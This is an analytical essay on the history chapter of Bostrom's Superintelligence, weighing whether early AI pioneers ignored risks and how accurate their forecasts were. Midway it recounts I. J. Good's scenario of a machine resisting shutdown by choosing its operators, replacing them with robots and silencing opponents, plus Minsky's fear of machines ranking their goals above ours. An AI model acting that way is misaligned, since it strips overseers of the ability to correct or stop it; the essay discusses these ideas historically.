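Putting Wiener in an endnote lets Bostrom quote the whole sentence, which runs to more than sixty words, and give a proper reference without slowing down a chapter that is supposed to be quick. He also tells readers in the preface that they can find more detail in the endnotes.

But the note is more than 250 pages away from the claim it qualifies, and some readers can't see it at all. A preview of the 2016 paperback includes all of chapter 1, with its note numbers, but none of the notes. Someone who reads only the preview sees Good presented as the only early figure who thought about machines beyond the human level, and finds no mention of Wiener.

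The index isn't much help either. It has entries for Turing and von Neumann, which cover some of the endnotes about them, but none for Wiener. His omission looks more like an oversight than a judgement about his importance, since Good's entry gives only page 4 and omits all the notes about Good.

There are innocent explanations for where Bostrom mentions each man. The simplest is length, since he promises only a "quick glance" at the history, and one good quotation is enough to introduce the idea of an intelligence explosion. He is also trying to interest the reader in what comes next, not to credit everyone who deserves it.

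Bostrom may have kept von Neumann's remark out of the main text to avoid the word "singularity". He drops the word soon after the sentence that carries note 2, because he thinks it has picked up an "unholy" air of techno-utopianism. It is the most memorable word in von Neumann's remark, so putting the remark in the main text would have drawn attention to it. This doesn't explain the placement of Turing and Wiener, whose warnings don't use the word.

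Length is probably the main reason Wiener's sentence is not in the main text. But it would also have been awkward there, a few lines from the statement that the pioneers "gave no lip service" to any safety concern. Bostrom would have had to soften that statement or explain why Wiener did not count.

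## Did the founders of AI ignore the risks, as the chapter says?

On pages 5 and 6 of the paperback, Bostrom writes that the AI pioneers mostly did not consider machines more intelligent than people, and mostly did not accept that their work might be dangerous. The claim about danger is roughly right for the 1950s and 1960s, though he overstates it. The claim about superhuman machines is less accurate, because Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the best-known founders, both said in those decades that machines would overtake people.

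### How much the hedges allow

Because of "mostly" and "for the most part", a few exceptions can't refute either claim. But in the next sentence Bostrom writes, without a hedge, that the founders "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought" to the dangers or the ethics of building artificial minds. He finds this astonishing even for a period that was not very good at assessing its own technology.

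People pay lip service to a concern when they mention it without really caring about it. One insincere sentence from one founder would therefore be enough to disprove "no lip service", but passing remarks, however many, would not disprove "no serious thought".

Bostrom offers little evidence for either phrase. Note 11, on the claim about danger, contains only exceptions to it. In note 12, on the astonishing gap, he cites two papers from 2008, one by Yudkowsky and one on why people should assess dangerous technologies before they become feasible. Neither is a history of early AI. Showing that people didn't discuss something is hard, but readers can't tell whether Bostrom had searched the pioneers' writings or was passing on a general impression.

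### Did the founders think past the human level?

Simon discussed the prospect of machines surpassing human intellect in 1957, eight years before Good's passage. In *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), the historian Edward Moore Geist quotes a speech in which Simon said machines could already think, learn and create. Simon expected them to handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future". He then said people would have to consider their role in a world where machines outstripped their "intellectual power and speed".

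Geist adds that Simon and his colleague Allen Newell hoped their General Problem Solver would be the start of superhuman machine intelligence. They tried to make the program improve itself, which Geist thinks was almost certainly the first attempt to build a self-improving reasoning machine. Bostrom describes the program in chapter 1 but doesn't mention what they hoped it would start or that they tried to make it improve itself.

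Minsky's statement comes from a September 1966 article in *Scientific American*. He wrote that once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". As the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, people would start to see in it what they call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. He thought it unreasonable to expect machines to come close to human intelligence and then stop, and he left open whether people could keep control of them.

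This is very close to Bostrom's image of a train passing through Humanville Station, and it was published 48 years earlier. Bostrom doesn't cite the article in his notes to the chapter, although he quotes a forecast from the book Minsky published a year later. Beside it he quotes a forecast from only one other founder, Simon. So both of his examples of over-optimistic pioneers had considered the risks that he says the pioneers mostly ignored.

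The Dartmouth proposal is weaker evidence than it looks. McCarthy and his co-authors wanted to find out how to make machines "improve themselves", words that Bostrom quotes on the same page as "no lip service". The phrase probably meant little more than learning, though it could be read as an early hint of an intelligence explosion. A machine can improve itself and still be far below the human level in general, as Samuel's checkers program was. Ray Solomonoff, a participant, presented a paper on self-improvement at the workshop. According to Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, it was about machines that get better by induction, learning from examples without a teacher.

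Ray Solomonoff did write about superhuman machines later. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) describes six milestones, ending with machines whose capacities go well beyond those of a single human. He reasoned partly from price. If a machine equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every four years, there would be ten doublings by 2025, and 10,000 such machines would then cost about $100 million. But the paper came nearly thirty years after Dartmouth, which is rather late to count as a pioneer's early thinking.

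Bostrom has only a weak defence of "mostly". He could point to the early researchers who seem to have written nothing about the risks, but the exceptions include Simon and Minsky.

### The exceptions in note 11

The note begins with Wiener's long sentence about machines that act too fast for people to interfere. The other three get only a line or two each, so readers can't see how much they had to say.

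Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and called for an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good says he raised the subject mainly because he hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of getting the machine soon justified the discussion, because the consequences would be so large. Bostrom makes the same argument straight after Good's 1965 passage, though he may well have reached it independently, since it is a common argument about large risks.

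Good also explained why people could not simply switch the machine off:

1. The machine recommends its own operators. It suggests paying them well, and it picks older men who don't worry about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces the operators with robots, so that nobody can cut the power.
3. It gets people to laugh at its opponents as "Ludditeniks". Later, if necessary, it imprisons or executes them.

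He gave the risks much more than lip service. He concluded that people had to watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians. He then asked what a world of machines would be worth after humanity had died out. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, it would be a "zombie world" with a utility of zero. He thought many human societies had been worse, because most of their members lived in misery, so he preferred the zombie world.

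Good's 1982 article, "Ethical Machines", is about where a machine's ethics should come from. He observed that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and he did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. Bostrom writes in note 11 that Good foreshadowed some of the ideas of *indirect normativity*, which means letting a superintelligence help decide what it should value. Bostrom explains this approach in chapter 13, *Choosing the criteria for choosing*. He starts from a similar worry, that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong.

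The two proposals differ in their order, though. Good would build the machine and then ask it the question. In Bostrom's version, the machine would start with the goal of acting on its best estimate of what some ideal standard requires, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Good's version is circular in the same way as his 1965 remark about docility.

By the late 1970s, if Edward Fredkin reported him correctly, John McCarthy had similarly suggested asking an AI what people should do. Fredkin described the idea in the interview in Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and objected that it "presumes the good guys have it first".

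Much of what Fredkin said in that interview could have appeared in a book from the 2010s. He expected machines to become very smart very fast, and to do in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford, he said, the university's AI laboratory might suddenly have immense power. He doubted that people could easily keep a machine a million times smarter than themselves as a slave, or rely on switching it off. He also thought cheap hardware would let someone working alone build one, so licences were useless and stopping the research was impossible. He wanted people to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit society as a whole.

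Bostrom reduces all this to a remark that Fredkin had "worries". But Fredkin also provides some of the best evidence for Bostrom's general claim, because he said he couldn't persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. His colleagues got annoyed. They either told him to wait until it was more obvious that artificial intelligence was coming, or agreed with him but thought he would do the world a disservice by mentioning it. These people had considered the danger, at least briefly, and preferred not to discuss it, so part of what Bostrom describes as a failure of imagination may have been reluctance.

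Bostrom writes that Minsky was discussing many of the key worries "by 1984". In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) expects people to stop writing detailed programs and simply tell large, intelligent programs what they want. He thinks this is risky for several reasons. People who let a servant choose the means may find out too late that it has misunderstood their goals. They may also fool themselves into thinking they have clear wishes that they merely can't express.

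He calls it the "ultimate risk" that people will build goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for the machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. He expects people to be tempted anyway, partly to avoid the effort of working out what they want. He suggests that many people, given three wishes by a genie, would use the first to ask what to wish for.

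The note is accurate about what Minsky was writing in 1984, but the date makes his concern look more recent than it was. In 1979 McCorduck quoted him as saying that some people should be worrying about whether AI would be "a huge disaster some day" or one of the best events in the universe. Minsky had already raised the possibility of losing control in the 1966 article, ten years after Dartmouth.

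### People Bostrom leaves out

Arthur Samuel, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960 with a short article that he called a refutation. He denied that a machine has a will and argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's intentions or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

Samuel, an early AI researcher, had therefore read a published warning and replied in print, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's phrase "no serious thought". But Samuel denied that the danger existed, which fits Bostrom's other statement, that the pioneers didn't countenance the possibility of risk.

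The reply also misses Wiener's main point, that a machine pursuing a badly chosen purpose can do harm without having a will. A later writer who takes the threat seriously makes the same correction in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticising the sceptic Michael Shermer for seeming to believe that a superintelligence would need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous.

Outsiders saw a problem more easily. lukeprog quotes a 1966 text by Cade, a British writer who did not work in AI. Cade argued that a nation which built a superhuman machine would want its advice on major decisions. Limiting the machine's information would make the advice worse, but without limits the machine would in effect run the country. Other nations would have to follow or submit, until a single authority ruled the whole Earth. Cade was not one of the pioneers, so his warning doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim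 about them. If anything, it makes their silence look stranger, because an outsider could work out the danger by assuming that such machines were possible.

Solomonoff, who was later at Dartmouth, was concerned about the dangers before the field had a name, but his experience as a student also helps Bostrom's case. In his third year at the University of Chicago, in about 1949, he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and nobody responded.

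Views of the risk had changed by the early 1970s. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park and later led AI research in Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field and reported the results in *Nature* in 1973. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Their answers surely count as lip service, if not serious thought, and nobody who had read only Bostrom's chapter would expect so many of them to have acknowledged the risk.

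Joseph Weizenbaum is the most surprising omission. He wrote ELIZA, the program imitating a psychotherapist that Bostrom describes in chapter 1, and then became one of the field's fiercest critics. Weizenbaum (1972) begins *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* by making fun of the typical essay on that subject, which first praises everything that computers have done and then adds a caution about the problems they bring. Such lip service was evidently common enough to parody by then, although those essays were about computers generally, not artificial minds.

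In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. Bostrom cites the book, but in note 19, among his sources for what machines have achieved. Its place in the list suggests he is using it to support the remark that programs can outperform junior doctors at some kinds of diagnosis.

Bostrom wrote that the pioneers ignored any "ethical qualm related to the creation of artificial minds", but Weizenbaum had written a book about such qualms. Bostrom could reply that Weizenbaum was not worried about superintelligence. That would be a good reason to omit him from a list of people who feared a machine takeover, but Bostrom's claim was broader than that.

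### Who counts as a pioneer?

Bostrom treats Wiener, who had been warning about machines since the 1940s, as an exception among the AI pioneers. The founders of AI might not have counted him as a pioneer of their field. Grace Solomonoff writes that McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid the word "cybernetics", because otherwise he would have had to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

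If only the people at Dartmouth count as pioneers, Minsky is the only exception left in note 11, because Wiener, Good and Fredkin no longer qualify, and the pioneers look even more careless than Bostrom suggests. But Simon's speech, Samuel's reply and Minsky's 1966 article then become relevant, and Bostrom mentions none of them in the note. If Turing, Wiener and Good also count, it is hard to argue that the pioneers ignored the danger, since all three had written about it by 1960.

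The answer also depends on the cut-off date, which Bostrom doesn't give. Before 1960, Simon had asked what role people would have among superior machines, but there is little sign that anyone at Dartmouth had published a worry about safety. By 1980, Minsky, Weizenbaum, Fredkin and a fair number of Michie's anonymous respondents had expressed worries.

Some people who share Bostrom's concerns tell the opposite story about the field. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which lists eminent researchers who take the risk seriously, says that leaders in AI have helped to raise the issue "from the very beginning". Bostrom wanted to persuade readers that people had neglected the problem, while the blogger wanted to persuade them that it was respectable. The early record contains a few warnings and a lot of silence, so a writer can easily find support for either account.

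Commercial and political motives may explain some of the silence. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the field's long habit of bold predictions partly to vague core concepts and partly to the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. Grba is discussing predictions rather than risk, but researchers who gain by promising a lot also have a reason to keep quiet about danger. That explanation fits the annoyance of Fredkin's colleagues better than a tired "speculation muscle" does.

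### Geist's criticism

Geist almost reverses Bostrom's complaint about the founders. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article of 30 July 2015, he argues that they did expect machines smarter than people but were wrong about how to create them, and that Bostrom has revived their discredited assumptions. Wilks also says the book revives an older notion, but he thinks science fiction was one of the motives.

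According to Geist, the founders believed that a few powerful methods of inference would be enough. The General Problem Solver compared its present state with its goal and chose steps that reduced the difference. It could solve logic puzzles but was bad at practical problems, because people can rarely specify those completely. In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concluded that almost any inference method would do and that a system's power came from its knowledge. Geist infers that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining its inference methods.

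He doesn't think more knowledge would solve the problem either. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had shown that answering a simple query can take exponential time in the worst case, even in languages for representing knowledge that look trivial. A machine might store far more knowledge than any human has and take longer and longer to use it.

Geist's other example is EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. EURISKO could revise its own concepts and its rules for finding new rules. But most of its new ideas were stupid, and Lenat had to supervise it and eventually limit how much it could change itself. Geist thinks a self-improving machine would change the meaning of its goals as it invented new concepts, and that Bostrom's plan of giving it friendly goals would therefore fail.

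Most of these objections have decent replies. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a system can do rather than how it reasons, and he expects the ability to learn to be central to any such system. He tells much of the same history in chapter 1, and replies that the pioneers' mistakes leave open how hard the remaining problems are. The worst-case results also apply to people, who get by with fallible rules of thumb, as Geist points out. Geist gives no strong reason why a machine couldn't have much better ones.

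In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) gave critics who dwell on the limits of present AI a different answer: even if highly intelligent machines are decades away, keeping them safe is difficult enough to justify serious research now. (The journal accepted his review twelve days before Geist's article came out, so he was not replying to Geist.) This is a good reply to the argument that current programs are weak, but a less effective one to the argument that intelligence has a ceiling, which Brundage treats as unsettled. He quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that growing complexity might one day stop machines from becoming more intelligent, and that people may face the same limit.

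Even if the EURISKO argument is correct, it is hardly reassuring, because machines whose goals change as they improve would be harder to control. Geist expects this problem in systems of near-human intelligence, which he considers much more plausible than superintelligent ones. His remarks on neural networks are the most dated. He wrote in 2015 that neural networks had yet to show the sort of reasoning that EURISKO did, but they now write software and prove theorems.

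## Were early AI researchers as optimistic as the chapter says?

Bostrom finds the founders' silence about risk astonishing partly because he thinks they expected human-level machines soon. Some of the most famous founders did, but other early researchers expected a much longer wait, and most gave no date. Bostrom also says that people in the 1940s often placed such machines about twenty years ahead, but he gives no evidence from that decade to support this.

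### Why twenty years?

Bostrom says the expected date has receded by a year every year, so twenty years was still a common forecast in 2014. He calls two decades a "sweet spot" for anyone predicting radical change, because it is close enough to get attention but leaves time for a string of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Shorter forecasts are riskier, because a technology that will matter greatly in five or ten years is usually in limited use already. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

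Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, discusses a similar explanation in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*. He suspects that forecasters don't even need to retire, since people check predictions so rarely that waiting for everyone to forget is enough.

The point about careers fits some of the pioneers better than others. Herbert Simon was in his forties when he predicted that machines would match human workers within twenty years. But in 1957, at 41, he also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, well before he could expect to retire. It took forty years for that to happen.

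### The quotations in note 7

Note 7, the endnote to the twenty-year claim, contains two "oft-repeated" statements, one from Simon's 1965 book and one from Marvin Minsky's 1967 book. Both were written about two decades too late to show what people expected in the 1940s.

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know how much past hype should count against current forecasts. He concluded that some, but not all, of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level machines might need only a couple of decades of work. He also found that some of the best-known predictions were less hyped than people commonly claim.

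One of Muehlhauser's examples is Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the twenty years ran out in 1980, not 1985. Simon went straight on to explain that people would still have jobs, because he expected employers to divide the work by comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is a hundred times better than a person at accounts and twice as good at driving a digger. If machines are scarce, it pays to give them the accounts and leave the digging to people. Simon thought people would keep work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

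Muehlhauser takes this to mean that Simon may not have been talking about human-level machines. That seems too generous, because comparative advantage explains why people would still be employed even if machines could do everything. The technical forecast is therefore just as bold in context. The short quotation leaves out the rather mild economic future that Simon expected such machines to bring.

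Bostrom is right to call Minsky an optimist. In the 1967 passage, Minsky was convinced that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm within a generation, though a generation is more like 25 or 30 years than twenty. Six years earlier, aged 33, he had said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

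Bostrom could have found a much wilder prediction, though note 7 doesn't use it. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed a remark in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the journalist, Brad Darrach, was not reliable. He called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

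Simon's 1957 speech, co-written with Allen Newell and published in *Operations Research* early in 1958, would have been another good source. Besides a computer chess champion, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) remarks on how much such well-informed people expected to happen in about ten years.

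### Turing and Good as checks

Alan Turing was writing about intelligent machines in the 1940s, so his forecasts are closer to what Bostrom needs. In the first, from 1950, Turing thought that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough to fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. That falls far short of general intelligence, though Turing (1950) also accepted that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine, which could think very differently from a person.

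Turing made a second, longer forecast in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, which the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts the exchange. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred. Turing agreed, and said it would take at least a hundred years.

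I. J. Good fits Bostrom's description far better. In his 1959 report he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within a century. In 1962 he chose 1978 for the start of an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date therefore moved from 1979 to 1994, more than a year per year, although he was not forecasting exactly the same machine each time.

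| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A computer that fools 30% of questioners for five minutes | About 50 |
| Turing | 1952 | A computer with a chance when no questions are barred | At least 100 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 10 |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 13 to 30 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 20 |
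| Good | 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 16 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI substantially solved | A generation |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 14 to 34 |

### Counting the predictions

Note 7 also cites a systematic study, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The study used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the answer of the median expert in a group.

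The study found that predictions clustered around AI arriving 16 to 25 years after the forecast. This range contained 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The study found no support for the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

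The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column about how people reached their predictions as showing who was an expert. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which came two years after Bostrom's book.

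Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field and counted those that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. This fits Bostrom's wording quite well, since he attributes the habit in his own day to "futurists" interested in general intelligence, not to the whole field of AI.

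The data are much weaker on the early period. They begin in 1950, so they don't cover the 1940s. Muehlhauser found that only five of the 65 forecasts by individuals came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. That is too few to show people making the same forecast decade after decade, which is what a date that recedes by a year every year suggests.

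A poll from the start of that gap gives a different impression of the field. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported that 27% of the 67 computer scientists he had asked expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later. Armstrong's method counts a whole poll like this as one prediction, the same as a single enthusiast's guess.

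### The Dartmouth proposal

Bostrom's main evidence for the mood of 1956 is the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which he says reflects the delegates' "optimistic outlook". He quotes most of its first paragraph, cutting only the place and the season, but his version has "make machines that use language" where the original has "make machines use language". The extra "that" could help identify later writers who copied the passage from him.

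The four organisers promised less than people often remember. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. For the summer, they hoped for a significant advance on *one or more* of a list of problems. Armstrong said in a talk that they were "basically predicting AGI or near-AGI" from a few months' work, but the paragraph contains no such prediction.

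He and two co-authors later took a more careful view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). They read the full proposal and did not find it excessively optimistic. The organisers had split the problem into sensible parts. They knew that exhaustive search was inefficient and that machines would have to cope with randomness and unreliable components. They had built computers or worked on the theory behind them, and had often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it. Nobody yet knew that parsing a sentence would be so much harder for a computer than difficult arithmetic.

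There were reasons for doubt even then. The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory (about nine kilobytes). Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the proposal was plausible at the time but badly wrong, and that its authors should have admitted more uncertainty.

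The Dartmouth proposal was also an application for money. Bostrom mentions that it was sent to the Rockefeller Foundation, but not that applicants have an obvious reason to sound hopeful. It is fair evidence of what the organisers were willing to promise, but weaker evidence of what all ten participants believed.

### The less optimistic researchers

One of the organisers, the information theorist Claude Shannon, was soon fairly sceptical. In 1961 he said that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer from any that then existed, and that designing one might be very hard for people. In 1963 he did not expect imitating nerve cells to produce spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long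 way in the future".

At the 1961 discussion, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live that long.

Journalists could be cautious too. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that a "colossal job" remained.

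It is unclear how optimistic McCarthy was early on. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying it would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser could not find an earlier source for that line and guesses that McCarthy was at first about as hopeful as Simon and Minsky.

Most early papers on AI contain no forecast, so any collection of predictions probably over-represents optimists. Researchers who expected an intelligent machine within twenty years had more reason to publish a prediction than those who had no idea how long it would take.

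### Hype and winters

The chapter next describes this optimism as part of a pattern in which periods of "hype and high expectations" alternate with disappointment. In 1965, before either of the two AI winters Bostrom identifies, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already describing AI research as a series of early successes, lofty claims, unexpected difficulties and let-downs. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report expecting to dislike it and found it largely correct. Bostrom doesn't mention Dreyfus in the text of the chapter.

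The date of the first AI winter is less certain than Bostrom makes it seem. He puts it in the mid-1970s. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig date the start of the trouble to 1966, when a critical report led the US government to cancel its funding for machine translation. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept money coming in. Bostrom calls Nilsson's history the most comprehensive yet written, but he places the first winter at the start of the period Nilsson describes as a boom.

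Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow area, and not about human-level machines. Bostrom writes that the smaller systems brought little benefit and the larger ones were expensive and cumbersome. But one expert system, R1, which configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1984, at least some senior researchers had learned from the 1960s. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel that year to warn their colleagues against promising too much.

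Some scholars of science and technology object that insiders such as Pamela McCorduck, Daniel Crevier and Nilsson wrote the standard histories of AI. They complain that these histories begin at Dartmouth, describe progress with a few setbacks, and discuss only two critics, Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle. They would like more attention given to people such as Mortimer Taube, a librarian and computing entrepreneur who attacked AI in 1961 as a waste of public money based on bad philosophy.

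This is partly true. Michie, writing in Britain, mentions a starting point in a Turing paper from nine years before Dartmouth. Bostrom follows the American version, and his chapter mentions early sceptics only as unnamed people who said no machine could ever do X and were later proved wrong. But the insiders did not hide the founders' mistakes. Crevier wrote plainly that their schedule had been far ahead of reality. McCorduck was a writer, not an AI researcher, though she was close enough to the field to write a book with one of its leaders. And not every forgotten critic argued well. Muehlhauser stopped reading Taube's book after four chapters because Taube relied on a theorem about the limits of formal systems without explaining why human brains would escape the same limits.

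### What the optimism does for the book

Bostrom mentions the failed forecasts early because a sceptical reader will already be thinking of them. He replies that past over-prediction doesn't show that AI is impossible. The pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but that doesn't establish how great the difficulty is or how much remains. He adds that a problem which looks hopeless sometimes has a simple solution, though he thinks the reverse is more common.

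The logic is sound, but the failures still matter. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they get quick feedback, and that people forecasting AI get almost none. It is also much easier to predict how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. They give the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, which nobody could date. They conclude that everyone should be much less certain about dates, whether early or late.

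Bostrom largely agrees, since he thinks the experts in his polls gave too little probability to late arrival. He had been bolder himself in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. He doesn't mention this in the paragraph about forecasters.

Bostrom also uses this optimism to make a second point, where the exaggeration matters more. He writes that the pioneers failed to look beyond human-level AI "notwithstanding their belief" that it was imminent. That is a fair complaint against anyone who expected such machines in twenty years and never asked what would come next, but a much weaker one against Shannon, who thought the question was remote, or the 42% in Michie's poll who expected to wait more than half a century.

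### The receding date in 2026

The *Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. If the date had kept receding, forecasters in 2026 would be talking about the mid-2040s. Hassabis may be wrong, since he runs a company that sells AI, and Simon was also an expert when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But his forecast is much shorter than Bostrom's twenty-year sweet spot, and people will be able to check it while he is still working. It also meets Bostrom's test for short forecasts, because the technology is already in use.

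## Which earlier collections of quotations did the chapter draw on?

Bostrom probably drew his few pages of history from several earlier texts, because no single collection contains all the material. He very likely came across Good's famous passage and von Neumann's remark in Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity. He names Pamela McCorduck's history of AI as his source for Edward Fredkin. Luke Muehlhauser or his colleagues probably pointed him to Good's little-known 1970 article. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute in California, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was collecting early warnings about AI while Bostrom was writing. It is unclear where Bostrom found Wiener's sentence.

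### What would count as evidence?

Four kinds of clue bear on the question, and they differ a lot in strength:

- Bostrom may cite a work in his endnotes. That shows he knew of it, but he could still have taken a particular quotation from the original or from someone else.
- The chapter may share a reference with an earlier text. The rarer the reference, the more this tells us.
- Both texts may have the same odd wording or the same mistake. This is usually the best evidence of copying, since two people seldom make the same slip independently.
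- Bostrom may have known the compiler. By itself this shows only that he had the opportunity.

A shared reference is stronger evidence that Bostrom used a compilation if he would have been unlikely to cite it otherwise. Barrat remarks in the extract at Gizmodo that Good's 1965 passage is "rarely left out" of discussions of AI and the singularity. Suppose nine in ten writers would quote it without having read a certain compilation, and all would after reading the compilation. The passage is then only about 1.1 times as likely to appear in Bostrom's book if he used the compilation (1 to 0.9), which is very weak evidence. Now suppose one writer in a hundred would cite Good's 1970 article without having read the compilation, but half would after reading it. The ratio is then 50 (0.5 to 0.01). These figures are only illustrative, but the real difference between the two articles is of roughly this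 kind.

Even a shared rare reference may not show that Bostrom used a collection, because both writers may have taken it from a third writer, or the compiler may have taken it from Bostrom.

### The works Bostrom cites

McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) is the clearest case, because Bostrom says in note 11 that Fredkin's interview is in it. He cites the book again in note 13, for the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems. He could also have found Minsky's remark that AI might be "a huge disaster some day" there, but he doesn't use it, and dates Minsky's worries to 1984 instead. Perhaps he had forgotten the remark, or someone else had pointed him to the pages on Fredkin.

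Bostrom drew on Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) for the general history of the field, and cites it in three of the chapter's notes. One note discusses a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth about how many thinking tasks machines had mastered, which Bostrom considers an overstatement. Nilsson mostly describes programs and the people who wrote them, so his book was a better source on the Dartmouth workshop than on fears about AI.

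Bostrom may have drawn on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook more than his notes suggest. He lists it in a note on probability and decision-making. The textbook's short history of AI has a section called "Early enthusiasm, great expectations", and it explains McCarthy's "Look, Ma, no hands!" as the researchers' answer to people who thought a machine could never do X. Bostrom has a section called "Great expectations", and he explains the joke in the same way, including the X, without giving a reference. He could have taken the title from Dickens, but the joke and its explanation together seem to come from the textbook.

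Three of Bostrom's other sources could each have supplied Good's 1965 passage or at least led him to it. Vinge's essay quotes it, along with Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) mentions both men. The philosopher David Chalmers begins *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) with Good's argument.

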